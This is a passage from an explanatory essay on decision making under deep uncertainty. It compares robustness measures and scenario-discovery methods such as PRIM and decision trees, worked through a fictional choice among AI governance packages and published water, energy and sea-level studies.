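| 20 | **94%** | 80% | 80% |
| 40 | 94% | 80% | **100%** |
| 100 | 94% | 94% | **100%** |

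Every package ranks first at some threshold. Staged release leads alone from 6 to just under 30, ties with licensing for first from 30 to just under 40, and loses the lead to licensing alone from 40 to just under 200. If the parties chose a threshold of 10 because it was a round number, they made staged release the winner without intending to.

McPhail and colleagues suggest that a demanding threshold makes the pass fraction more risk-averse and a lenient one makes it less so, but the opposite happens in this example. When the parties tighten the threshold from 10 to 7, licensing's pass fraction falls from 50% to zero because losses of 8 now fail, while losses of 400 count no more than before. The package that avoids disasters ranks first only under a lenient threshold, set just below the level of disaster. A party that insists on a strict threshold because it fears catastrophe could easily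 get the package it fears most.

The simplest protection is to publish a curve showing the pass fraction at every threshold. If the analyst instead plots the share of futures in which a package *fails* against the threshold, the area under the curve is the mean loss. For staged release, the area is 4.0 for thresholds from 0 to 4, 1.4 from 4 to 6, 0.4 from 6 to 8 and 23.5 from 8 to 400, for a total of 29.3. A single pass fraction gives the height of this curve at only one point. At a threshold of 10, the height is 6%, which looks harmless, but it stays at 6% until the threshold reaches 400.

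The parties can also keep their threshold and measure how far a package misses it. The 2021 guide by McPhail and colleagues includes a transformation for this. For losses, it gives 0 if the package meets the threshold and *L(i, j)* − *T* if it does not. Averaged over the 1,000 futures, this excess loss is 23.4 for staged release, 18.4 for compute reporting and 5.8 for licensing. Licensing ranks first because its average is lowest, even though it misses the threshold more often than the other two.

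The choice of futures still matters after this change. In one of the guide's worked examples, a town needs a minimum economic benefit from a lake, and the analyst scores each plan by its shortfall at the 50th percentile. Staged release would score zero, the best possible result, on such a measure because it misses the threshold in only 6% of futures.

The range of each parameter also affects a plan's pass fraction. In *Robustness* (2023), lecture notes on a similar lake, narrowing one range raises a plan's pass fraction from 41% to 58%.

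### Several goals at once

If harm, delay and concentration of power each have a threshold, a package passes in a future only if it meets all three. An analyst has to count those futures directly, because the joint pass fraction can't be calculated from the separate ones. For example, a package that meets its harm threshold in 90% of futures and its delay threshold in 80% could meet both in anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the failures fall in the same futures.

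Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, favour this kind of joint score. They studied water utilities in the Research Triangle, a fast-growing region of North Carolina. The utilities could restrict water use in a drought, buy water from one another, save money for bad years or take out insurance. Different choices of measure, along with other differences in method, led to substantially different plans.

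In *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, a 2016 presentation of the work, Reed and Herman list the requirements the utilities had stated: reliability above 99%, water restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and worst-case costs below 5%, presumably of revenue. They then identified the best plan under each of four robustness measures, two based on regret and two on thresholds. Only the measure that counted futures in which a plan met every requirement led to a plan that satisfied the utilities.

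This is good evidence that analysts should ask people what they need before choosing a score. It is weaker evidence that joint pass fractions are better in general, because the test was whether a plan met the requirements, and only the winning score included them. If the utilities had asked for the smallest possible loss in the worst drought, another measure might have won.

One of the requirements limits the worst-case cost, which Reed and Herman define by the worst 1% of financial outcomes. A plan with rare but ruinous losses would therefore fail in many futures. Negotiators of AI governance packages could add a similar limit on catastrophic harm to their own requirements, but the analyst would then need a model that estimates the chance of a catastrophe *within* each future.

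### How often measures disagree in practice

The 1,000-future example exaggerates on purpose. To see what happens with real plans, McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures, two at a time, in three water problems:

- **Southern Adelaide, Australia:** 72 plans for extending the water supply, tested in 125 futures and judged by the share of years in which supply meets demand.
- **Lake Como, Italy:** 19 policies for releasing water from the lake, tested in 28 futures. One goal was to prevent floods in the city of Como, and the other was to irrigate farms downstream.
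- **The Waas, a fictional river modelled on a branch of the Rhine:** 11 plans for flood protection, tested in 3,000 futures and judged by damage and by deaths.

For each pair of measures, the researchers counted how many pairs of plans both measures put in the same order. Here are some of the results:

| Measures compared | Adelaide | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
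|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and mean | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Mean and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Maximin and minimax regret almost always agree about floods on Lake Como but disagree about more than half of the pairs of plans in Adelaide. This is because many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst future, so maximin ranks them equal, and the researchers counted a tie on only one of the measures as a disagreement. The 46% figure therefore exaggerates the conflict, since maximin often tied two plans rather than ranking the worse one higher.

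If the ensemble contains one future in which every AI governance package ends in the worst outcome the model can represent, maximin will rank all the packages equal. That future will not affect the minimax regret ranking, because no package could have done better there.

Most of the very low figures came from a measure of how tightly a plan's results cluster around the middle. In Adelaide, it agreed with the mean on only 9% of the pairs. This is not very alarming, since a plan can perform consistently badly. The 2021 guide reports a similar disagreement in the lake problem, where McPhail and colleagues set the clustering measure aside because it did not measure how well the plans performed. The other measures mostly agreed.

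The 2018 comparison left out the pass fraction, which limits its usefulness to people who use Robust Decision Making. It found that the last step, aggregation, had the most influence. Two measures usually agreed if each took an average or used a single result. The pass fraction is also an average, so by that rule it should usually agree with the mean. In the AI example, it disagrees with the mean about all three pairs of packages.

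The researchers' other explanation fits better. Measures tend to agree when one option does better than another across most of the futures they use. If it does better in every future, none of the six measures above will rank it lower. The plans on the Waas may have come close to this, but the AI packages are far from it. Staged release is the best package in 640 futures and the worst in 60. Packages that work by different means will often have different weaknesses, so the measures are likely to rank them differently.

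Disagreement isn't inevitable, though. McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which a regret-based robust strategy, maximising expected utility and the precautionary principle led to similar results.

An earlier study by two of the 2018 co-authors compared five classical measures on Lake Como. The lake's operator has to balance floods against irrigation and may be more or less cautious. The study found that an analyst who misjudges how cautious the operator is tends to underestimate how well the lake will perform. Licensing raises the same difficulty, since its results depend on officials who will make their own decisions under uncertainty. An office that judges each model by its worst case will refuse far more models than one that judges by the average. The analyst should probably treat the officials' measure as another uncertain parameter.

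### Choosing a measure

A pass fraction is the right score when a limit is hard and all breaches of it are about equally bad. The software manual *rapid.robustness.metrics package* recommends it when the distance above or below the threshold doesn't matter.

The same system can have both kinds of threshold. In the 2021 guide, McPhail and colleagues treat a city's water supply as simple pass or fail if the threshold is the point where demand exceeds supply. If the threshold is the point where the city starts to restrict water use, they recommend measuring the shortfall, because less water means tighter restrictions. The distinction is sensible, but the first example is doubtful, because a city 1% short of water is much better off than one 50% short.

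Some AI policy goals are all-or-nothing. For example, a court either strikes down a licensing law or leaves it in force, and the government either learns about a dangerous model before its release or does not. For these goals, the share of futures in which a package succeeds is a reasonable summary.

For harm and delay, however, the parties need a measure that depends on the size of the loss. Under the threshold borrowed from California's SB 53, an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a million both count as failures. The differences in delay are less dramatic, but a 300-day wait could ruin a company, whereas a 31-day wait is a nuisance.

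They then have to choose between loss and regret. The guide recommends regret to people who want to avoid a decision that looks wrong in hindsight, such as the managers of a public water authority who might build an unneeded desalination plant. That is partly a concern about blame. A better reason to use regret is that it doesn't penalise a package for futures in which nothing would have helped. The case for loss is that the public suffers all of it, including the part that no package could have prevented.

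The last choice is how bad a future to use when scoring the packages. The guide expresses this as a percentile, from the worst case to the best, with the caveat that the percentile is not a probability.

The parties should settle all this before they see the results, because anyone who has read the table of six measures can find a respectable argument for whichever measure favours the package they already wanted.

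Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, advise analysts to use several measures of robustness. They compared five in designing a policy for Europe's transition to sustainable energy, and found it especially useful to report the average result and the spread around it separately. Doing so here would show that staged release has a much wider spread of losses than licensing.

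But the parties shouldn't choose a package by counting the measures it wins. Licensing beats staged release on four of the six measures, and all four results depend on the same 60 futures. Those futures account for 24 of the 29.3 points in staged release's mean loss, and they produce its worst loss, its largest regret and nearly all of its average loss in the worst tenth of futures. Without them, staged release ranks first on all six measures. The parties would do better to examine those 60 futures before arguing further about measures.

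## Finding what the failing futures have in common

Staged release fails in 60 of the 1,000 futures in the example, and the table of losses groups those 60 under "harm before release". In a real analysis, nobody would have grouped them beforehand. The analyst would have 60 rows of parameter values and would need to work out which conditions they share. Scenario discovery does this with a statistical search.

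RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the 2000s. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), Groves and Lempert applied it to water management in California. They based narrative scenarios on the cases that mattered most to the planners' choices.

Many scenario writers cut a long list of uncertainties to a few "megatrends" before anyone has worked out the consequences. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that this can discard surprising combinations. Scenario discovery instead tests all the parameters first and shortens the list afterwards.

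### Peeling away the futures that pass

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a *box*, meaning a range for each of a few parameters, in which failures are unusually common. For staged release, the search would go like this:

1. **Start with the whole space.** The first box contains all 1,000 futures, and 6% of them are failures.
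2. **List the possible cuts.** For each numerical parameter, the computer considers removing the 5% of futures with the lowest values or the 5% with the highest. Six parameters give 12 possible cuts. If a parameter has categories, such as whether a court strikes down the law, the computer considers removing each category.
3. **Peel off one slice.** The computer makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures. Suppose none of the 60 failures is among the 50 futures in which the least harm arises before release. Removing those 50 raises the share to 60 out of 950, or 6.3%.
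4. **Repeat.** The box shrinks until it reaches a minimum size that the analyst has set.
5. **Paste back.** The computer tries adding a thin slice to each side of the box, in case an earlier cut went too far, and keeps the addition if the share of failures rises.
6. **Choose a box.** The computer has saved every box along the way, and the analyst picks one.
7. **Search again.** The computer removes the futures in the chosen box and looks for another box among the rest.

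The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one unlucky cut does little damage. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) relates the number of peels *L* to the share *α* removed each time and the minimum size *β*:

(1 − *α*)^*L* = *β*.

With *α* and *β* both at 5%, the search takes about 58 peels. If each peel removed half of the remaining futures, it would take only four or five.

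The minimum box size matters when disasters are rare. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) sets it at 5%, which would be 50 of the 1,000 futures here. If a package led to disaster in only ten futures, at most 20% of the futures in a box of 50 could be failures, and the analyst might discard the box as a poor description. The analyst would then have to lower the minimum or, better, sample more futures in the region where the failures occur.

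The original rule for choosing cuts can also choose badly when a variable is a category, such as whether a court strikes down the law. Suppose a court does so in 500 of 1,000 futures, and removing those 500 would raise the share of failures from 6% to 8%. The original rule would select this cut over one that removes about 50 futures and raises the share to 6.3%, even though the larger cut discards 20 of the 60 failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the gain by the number of futures removed. That rule selects the smaller cut, which scores 0.006 percentage points per future, compared with 0.004 for the larger one.

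The new rule made little difference on two older datasets. It gave clearly better boxes on a third, which came from a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain factors and 20,000 futures. The rule is now the default in the most widely used software. According to ter Horst and colleagues, few other improvements to scenario discovery have been widely adopted.

### Coverage, density and simplicity

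Analysts judge a box by two numbers:

- **Coverage** = failures in the box ÷ all failures in the ensemble.
- **Density** = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box.

Analysts also want a box that people can understand. Nobody has a good formula for that, so they usually count the boxes and the parameters each one restricts. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, notes that the three aims conflict and that no all-purpose formula combines them. The software therefore offers many boxes and lets the user choose.

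Here are two boxes that a search might find for staged release. The conditions are fictional.

| | Wide box | Narrow box |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | More than 40% of harm arises before release, and AI outperforms experts before 2039 | The same two, and a dangerous model takes less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train |
| Futures in the box | 80 | 40 |
| Failures in the box | 54 | 38 |
| Coverage | 54 / 60 = 90% | 38 / 60 = 63% |
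| Density | 54 / 80 = 67.5% | 38 / 40 = 95% |
| Failures outside the box | 6 of 920 | 22 of 960 |

The wide box contains nearly all the futures in which staged release fails. Staged release fails in about two-thirds of the futures inside the box and in fewer than 1% of those outside it. It is almost sure to fail in the narrow box, but a legislator who treated that box as a complete description of the danger would miss more than a third of the failures.

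Which box is more useful depends on how the government would use it. Suppose it would switch from staged release to licensing if the conditions in the box arose. In each of the 60 disasters, switching would cut the loss from 400 to 40. In a false alarm, it would add at most 22 points, because licensing loses 30 where staged release loses 8. The wide box catches 16 more disasters than the narrow one, which cuts the total loss by 5,760 points, and its 24 extra false alarms add back at most 528, so it is much better here. High density would matter more if the response itself caused very large losses, as halting all AI training in the country would.

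A density of 67.5%, like a pass fraction, is not a probability. If the analyst deliberately sampled the severe region more heavily, coverage and density need the same weights as the pass fraction.

Officials may not be able to use such boxes. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested discovered scenarios with behavioural experiments and interviews in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. Interviewees found traditional scenarios easier to understand, but thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs. An analyst could reasonably use the computer to find the box and then write a short story about a future inside it.

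### Renewable energy and terrorism insurance

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, applied scenario discovery to a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions this would cost too much. They ran an existing simulation in 882 futures, varying nine uncertain factors by Latin hypercube sampling.

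EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for free software, repeats the search on their data. Its algorithm differs slightly from the original, so the figures differ a little too. The policy fails in 89 of the 882 futures. At the end of the peeling, the box contains 45 futures, all of them failures, but it covers only half of the failures and restricts six factors. A box from earlier in the search restricts four factors, with 75% coverage and 77% density. Dropping one doubtful condition leaves three:

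- The supply of cheap biomass (plant material for making fuel) is below about 756 million tons.
- The fallback source of biomass costs more than $150 a ton.
- Demand for transport responds weakly to price, so that a 10% price rise cuts it by about 4% at most.

This box has 76% coverage and 72% density. It is also easy to explain, since the country runs short of cheap plant material, pays a high price for more, and people keep driving. Neither of the two oil-supply factors appears in it, so Congress could have spent less time debating them.

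The search found no acceptable second box. The remaining 787 futures included 21 failures, and the best box scored 35%, well below the required 80%. (The tutorial calls this figure coverage, but it matches a density of 17 failures in 48 futures.) The 80% standard is sensible if a missed failure means somewhat higher fuel costs. If those 17 failures had been catastrophes, the analyst should have kept the box. Together, the two boxes would have covered 96% of the failures, with a density of 59%.

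A RAND study of terrorism insurance was more directly connected to a vote. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress promised to share insurers' losses from very large attacks, and by 2007 it was debating whether to continue. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the programme's cost to taxpayers under thousands of combinations of 17 parameters. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

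The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, it would save them money. Congress renewed the programme. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate. That is hard to verify, but the search did identify which of the 17 assumptions were worth debating.

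### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is a decision tree, usually built with an algorithm called CART (classification and regression trees). CART splits the ensemble in two at the value that best separates failures from passes, then keeps splitting the parts in the same way until they are small or nearly uniform. Every future ends up in one of the final boxes.

On the renewable energy data, the tree in EMA Workbench's tutorial has eight boxes, three of which contain no failures. The most useful box has 61% coverage and 64% density, with conditions only on transport demand and the fallback price of biomass. The tree uses the amount of fuel that a ton of biomass yields but not the biomass supply, which PRIM used. A legislator should therefore have more confidence in the two conditions that both methods found than in the others.

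A tree maps the whole space of futures, while PRIM lets the analyst choose between wide and narrow boxes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that trees often achieve better coverage and density, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

### Diagonal and disconnected regions

Both methods draw boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which fit some groups of failures poorly. Suppose licensing fails in every future where the review takes longer than rivals' lag (the time they need to catch up), because the last part of the wait protects nobody. If the review and the lag both vary evenly from 0 to 12 months, the failures fill a triangle on a chart of the two. A box with a lag under six months and a review over six months contains only failures, but it captures just half of all the failures. Widening it to a lag under eight months and a review over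 four raises coverage from 50% to 78% and lowers density from 100% to 87.5%.

The analyst can solve this by adding a column for the length of the review minus the lag. Every failure then meets a single condition, that the difference is above zero. This works only if the analyst suspects that the difference matters. A computer can search for such combinations, but it may return a weighted sum of months, operations and percentages that no legislator could use.

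If a package fails in two separate regions, a single box that spans both will wrongly include the safe futures between them. PRIM can avoid this by describing one region, removing the futures in it and searching again, though it sometimes merges the two regions anyway.

ter Horst and colleagues tested these difficulties on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They used 10,000 points and two shapes: a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, and a tilted barbell, which has two round regions joined by a thin bar. They compared PRIM and CART with a third algorithm, a tree that can make slanted cuts.

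| Shape | Method | Regions found | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | Slanted tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Slanted tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted tree should have had an advantage, but it did not find the four straight sides of the rectangle. Its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each combining both variables. The researchers conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. That seems right for a presentation to legislators, although PRIM missed almost a third of the barbell, including the bar. If the missed points represented disasters, the more complicated description might be worth using.

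### When mild failures hide the disasters

The usual search gives every failure the same label, however large the loss. This works for staged release because all 60 of its failures are disastrous. In 500 futures, licensing misses the threshold of 10, but in 440 of them the loss is only 14 or 30.

The search would probably begin with the 300 futures in which progress is slow and licensing loses 14. A box around them would have 60% coverage and 100% density. The second box might contain the 140 futures in which developers train below the compute threshold and licensing loses 30. Together the boxes would have 88% coverage and 100% density. That is an excellent score, and the analyst could easily stop there without describing the 60 futures in which licensing does worst.

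The same mistake would be more serious for compute reporting, which fails in 200 futures. The loss is 60 in 140 of those futures and 200 in each of the other 60. A box around the 140 would have 70% coverage and 100% density. Legislators who saw only that box would probably lower the compute threshold, which might do little about harm that arises before release.

The simplest remedy is to add a second, catastrophic threshold. If the parties set it at 100 points, compute reporting has 60 catastrophic failures and licensing has none. A new search would then describe the conditions behind those 60 alone. The parties could also add a second threshold for deaths, such as 10,000 alongside the 50 in California's law. The analyst should run both searches and report both sets of boxes, since mild failures also harm people.

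Analysts can also sort the failures into several classes, such as long delays, moderate harm and catastrophe. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared ways of doing this on 286 futures of the world economy. An earlier study had sorted these into five classes by how difficult it would be to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, with a sixth class for the leftovers. One approach was to run PRIM separately for each class. Another was to search for all the classes at once by reducing *Gini impurity*, which is

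1 − the sum of the squared shares of each class in the box.

A box with only one class has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two classes has 0.5.

For the fourth class, the separate search found a box with 21 futures of that class and only three others, while the combined search found no explanation. Impurity has a drawback when the aim is to find disasters, because a box with only successes scores as well as a box with only catastrophes. Compute reporting passes in 800 futures, so a combined search could mostly end up describing those. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found no clear winner overall and suggest combining several methods, but the separate search looks safer for a rare and disastrous class. Its boxes may overlap with those for milder classes, in which case the analyst should warn that either kind of failure could occur in the overlap.

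A third remedy is to weight each failure by its size. PRIM suits this well, since Friedman and Fisher designed it to find regions where a numerical result is high. The analyst can use the excess loss above the threshold in place of the 1 or 0. For compute reporting, this changes which scenario looks most important:

| Scenario | Futures | Excess loss in each | Share of failures | Share of excess loss |
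|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training below the compute threshold | 140 | 50 | 70% | 38% |
| Harm before release | 60 | 190 | 30% | 62% |

For licensing, the slow futures fall from 60% of the failures to 21% of the excess loss.

The weights are only as reliable as the estimates of the largest losses, which are usually the least certain numbers in the table. If the loss before release were 2,000 instead of 200, those 60 futures would account for 94% of the excess loss, and the others would barely affect the search. A catastrophic threshold of 100 would give the same result with either figure, so it is better to start with the threshold and use the weighted search as a check.

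### Patterns that arise by chance

Counting only catastrophes as failures leaves fewer failures to learn from, which makes false patterns more likely. Suppose an ensemble contains only five catastrophes, and none of the six parameters affects whether they occur. For any one parameter, the chance that all five fall in the same half of its range is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the six is about 32%, and with 20 parameters it would be 72%. An analyst might then tell legislators that catastrophes occur only when rivals are close behind, although the rivals' lag had no effect.

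PRIM makes this worse because it tries so many cuts. With 12 possible cuts at each of 58 peels, it compares about 700 boxes and keeps the ones with the most failures, including some that have so many only by chance.

One way to test a condition is to remove it and see how much the failure rate changes. In the renewable energy example, the doubtful condition concerned the cost of making fuel from cellulose, the tough part of plants. Adding it to the other three conditions raised the box's failure rate from 71.6% (68 of 95 futures) to 77% (67 of 87). If the condition were irrelevant, 87 futures with an average failure rate of 71.6% would still include at least 67 failures about 16% of the time. For each of the other three conditions, the corresponding chance was below one in 200,000.

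Analysts call these figures *quasi-p-values*. They are not true p-values because the computer picked each condition to raise the density, so conditions that raised it only by chance pass the test too often. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) builds the test into the search and rejects boxes that fail it. Its evolutionary algorithm finds slightly better boxes than an improved version of PRIM, but takes much more computation.

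Another test repeats the search on random samples of the same futures and counts how often it finds each condition again. EMA Workbench ran the search ten times. It found the three conditions in the final box every time and the condition on cellulosic fuel nine times, even though that condition had done badly on the other test. The samples all come from the same 882 futures, so a chance pattern in the original ensemble can reappear in most of them. Dropping the cellulosic fuel condition was reasonable, since doing so lowered density by only five percentage points and slightly raised coverage.

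Analysts can also use cross-validation, finding the box in one part of the ensemble and measuring its density in the rest. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) adapts the method to searches of this kind. Cross-validation avoids overstating the density by testing a box on the same futures that produced it, but with only five catastrophes there are almost none to hold back.

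If the model runs quickly, a better check is to simulate more cases. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* recommends active learning, in which the computer chooses new runs in the regions where more data would help most. For the narrow box, the analyst could draw 200 new futures that meet its three conditions and test staged release in each. If about 190 fail, the 95% density was accurate. If only 120 fail, the true figure is nearer 60%, and the analyst should check the 80 successes for a condition the search missed.

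## Deciding how much the failing futures should count

Once the parties have used a search to describe the futures in which staged release leads to disaster, they have to decide how much those futures should affect their choice. The pass fraction doesn't measure how bad those futures are, and maximin compares packages only by their worst outcomes.

### Severe, likely and decisive futures

People who say that a future "matters most" may mean that its losses are severe, that it is likely, or that the choice of package changes what happens in it. An analyst should keep these meanings separate, as the table does when comparing staged release with licensing in the fictional example.

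| Scenario | Largest loss under any package | Share of futures | Loss under staged release minus loss under licensing | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 14 | 30% | −10 | −3.0 |
| Harm after release | 9 | 50% | −2 | −1.0 |
| Training below the compute threshold | 60 | 14% | −22 | −3.1 |
| Harm before release | 400 | 6% | +360 | +21.6 |

Half the futures in the ensemble involve harm after release, but they hardly affect the choice because the two packages do almost equally well in them. Futures with harm before release affect the choice most, despite their small share, because the packages differ by 360 points in them.

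In another scenario, every package loses 1,000 points, perhaps because spies steal a dangerous model from a developer that obeyed every rule. This scenario is the most severe of all and might be quite likely. It is a good reason to look for a fourth package, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the existing three to another, because they all lose the same amount.

### The break-even probability

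The 6% figure for harm before release is a share of the futures, not a probability. The parties don't have to agree on the probability. They can calculate the break-even probability, at which two packages have equal expected loss, as Robalino and Lempert did for carbon taxes.

Let *p* be the probability of harm before release. Staged release does worse than licensing by 360 points in that scenario. In the other 940 futures, licensing does worse by 7.5 points on average (13.2 against 5.7). The packages are equal when

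*p* × 360 = (1 − *p*) × 7.5,

which gives *p* = 7.5 / 367.5, or about 2%.

| Probability of harm before release | Expected loss, staged release | Expected loss, licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| 2% | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| 5% | 25.4 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 45.1 | 15.9 |

Compute reporting is worse than licensing both inside the scenario and, on average, outside it, so it never has the lowest expected loss here.

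If one official puts the probability at 5% and another puts it at 40%, both should still choose licensing. So should a third official who can say only that it is between 3% and 50%. Someone who thinks it is 1% should choose staged release, and the group can then concentrate on whether the true figure is above or below 2%. Lempert describes RDM as an "agree-on-decisions" approach for this reason in the handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues.

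The possible mistakes also differ in size. Choosing licensing loses 7.5 points if the true probability is zero, while choosing staged release loses 29 if it is 10%. An official who finds 0% and 10% equally believable should therefore choose licensing.

The 2% figure assumes that the other three scenarios keep their proportions. If harm after release were the only alternative, the break-even probability would be 0.6%, and if training below the compute threshold were the only one, it would be 5.8%. Anyone who thinks harm before release is at least 6% likely should therefore prefer licensing to staged release, however they divide the remaining probability. The break-even probability also depends on how much staged release loses when harm comes before release. It would rise to 4.5% if the loss were 200 points instead of 400, and fall to 0.2% if the loss were 4,000.

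The 2% refers to harm on the scale of 400 points, so evidence about small incidents does not settle the matter. The break-ins during developers' tests in 2026 prove that harm can arise before release, but they were presumably far milder than that.

The parties should write down their probabilities before anyone shows them the break-even figure. Otherwise, an official who dislikes licensing and knows that the break-even figure is 2% can say 1%.

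### Sea-level rise at the Port of Los Angeles

The Port of Los Angeles had a similar choice. Its container terminals have not flooded in recent decades, but high-voltage cables run beneath them, 2.8 metres above mean sea level. When the port next upgraded a terminal, it could pay extra to protect the terminal against extreme sea-level rise. Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012), in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, examined whether the extra protection would be worthwhile.

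The researchers assumed that protection would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without it, frequent flooding might force the port to rebuild the terminal years before the end of its useful life. They tested the decision in 500 cases that varied five deeply uncertain factors, including when the sea might start to rise abruptly, how much storm surges might grow and how long the terminal would stay in use. In each case, they averaged the savings over 700 projections of the better-understood part of sea-level rise. Protection paid for itself in 173 of the 500 cases, and in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost.

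The researchers used scenario discovery to identify three conditions that together described 109 of the 173 cases: the sea rises rapidly and soon, storm surges grow noticeably, and the terminal lasts more than 50 years. Only four other cases met all three. The researchers calculated a break-even probability of 7% from the average savings inside and outside this scenario.

Lempert and colleagues only then turned to the evidence on how likely the scenario was. Two published ranges for sea-level rise implied a 14% to 16% chance of the first condition. For the whole scenario to reach 7%, the other two conditions would need a combined probability of at least 44% to 50%, or roughly two-thirds each. The port had never kept a terminal for that long, and growth in storm surges of that size was at the high end of scientific estimates. They concluded that the port could reasonably decline the protection.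 The port's staff put the cost of protection at 25% of the upgrade, which further weakened the case for it. At that price, only the lowest of the four facilities studied, the Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing, deserved serious consideration.

Counting the 500 cases would have led the researchers to the opposite decision from averaging them. Protection failed in 327 cases, so a count favours doing without it. But 113 cases, or 23%, met the three conditions, well above 7%, so the average savings across all 500 were positive and an equal weighting favours paying for protection. The count agreed with the evidence only by chance, because it used neither the evidence nor the size of the savings.

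A journal version, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018), adds that the 7% is a lower bound, because the calculation gives equal weight to every case within the scenario. If the cases with the largest savings are less likely than the others, the break-even probability is higher.

This could change the AI example a great deal. Suppose that staged release loses 60 points in 54 of its 60 disasters and 3,460 in the other six. The average loss is still 400, and the break-even probability is still 2%. If the parties decide that each of those six futures is a tenth as likely as each of the other 54, the average falls to 97 and the break-even probability rises to about 12%. By using a break-even figure, the parties avoid arguing about how likely the scenario is, but they may still have to argue about the relative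 likelihood of the futures within it.

The researchers also ran a conventional analysis, with a probability for nearly every factor, and reached the same recommendation. The chance that protection would pay never exceeded 16%, even for a terminal that lasted 100 years. To get that result, they had to treat the two published ranges for sea-level rise as equally likely, because they had no information favoring either. The break-even method let them postpone such guesses until they knew which ones mattered.

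### A lake with an unknown tipping point

The port could at least compare its scenario with published research, but for some disasters nobody knows at what point the danger begins. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a simulated lake that can absorb some pollution, but too much may turn it murky and choke it with algae, perhaps irreversibly.

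Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility and the precautionary principle with three versions of robust decision making: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing well enough across many futures, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches picked out similar strategies. McPhail and colleagues later summarised this finding too broadly, saying that robust, optimal and precautionary approaches all lead to similar results. Lempert and Collins also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

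Robust methods are more useful when people can propose compromises, a condition that is easy to overlook. A choice among three fixed AI packages includes nothing between staged release, which is cheap but fragile, and licensing, which is safer but slower.

A reasonable calculation can also go wrong in the lake example. *The Lake Problem*, a guide to this research, cites a 2003 study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock in which people who maximise expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically if they are unsure where its tipping point lies. An expected-value calculation is only as good as its probabilities, and people often learn where a tipping point is by crossing it.

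### Experiments with decision-makers

Do people choose better when analysts show them a plan's weaknesses instead of a forecast? Gong, Lempert and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts in a 2017 experiment, *Testing the scenario hypothesis*. Lempert cites it in his handbook chapter to support the view that talking about what is possible, rather than probable, helps people consider a wider range of futures. Parker and colleagues' interviews about computer-derived scenarios suggest the same.

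This is useful evidence about how people deliberate, but not about whether they make better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that such studies track how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, not long-run outcomes. They add that nobody could have tracked those outcomes yet, because the method is recent and the policies play out over decades. Considering more futures could also make people too cautious, if they give a vivid disaster more attention than its probability warrants.

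### Does counting futures make them equally likely?

Since experience cannot yet show whether ranking by pass fraction leads to good decisions, Mogensen and Thorstad examine the reasoning behind it. RDM's developers say that an older rule, the domain criterion, inspired their approach. M. K. Starr proposed it in 1966 for people who have no idea which state of the world is the true one:

1. Consider every possible way of assigning probabilities to the states.
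2. Give each of these assignments equal weight.
3. Find the option with the highest expected utility under each assignment.
4. Choose the option that comes first under the largest share of them.

Starr thought this was better than the Laplace rule, which relies on a single probability assignment in which every state is equally likely. In the AI example, licensing has the lowest expected loss under about 90% of all possible weightings of the four scenarios, although it has the worst pass fraction.

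But that 90% depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If the analyst merges the first three scenarios into one, keeping their existing proportions and changing nothing about AI, licensing wins whenever harm before release is more than 2% likely, which is 98% of the possible weightings.

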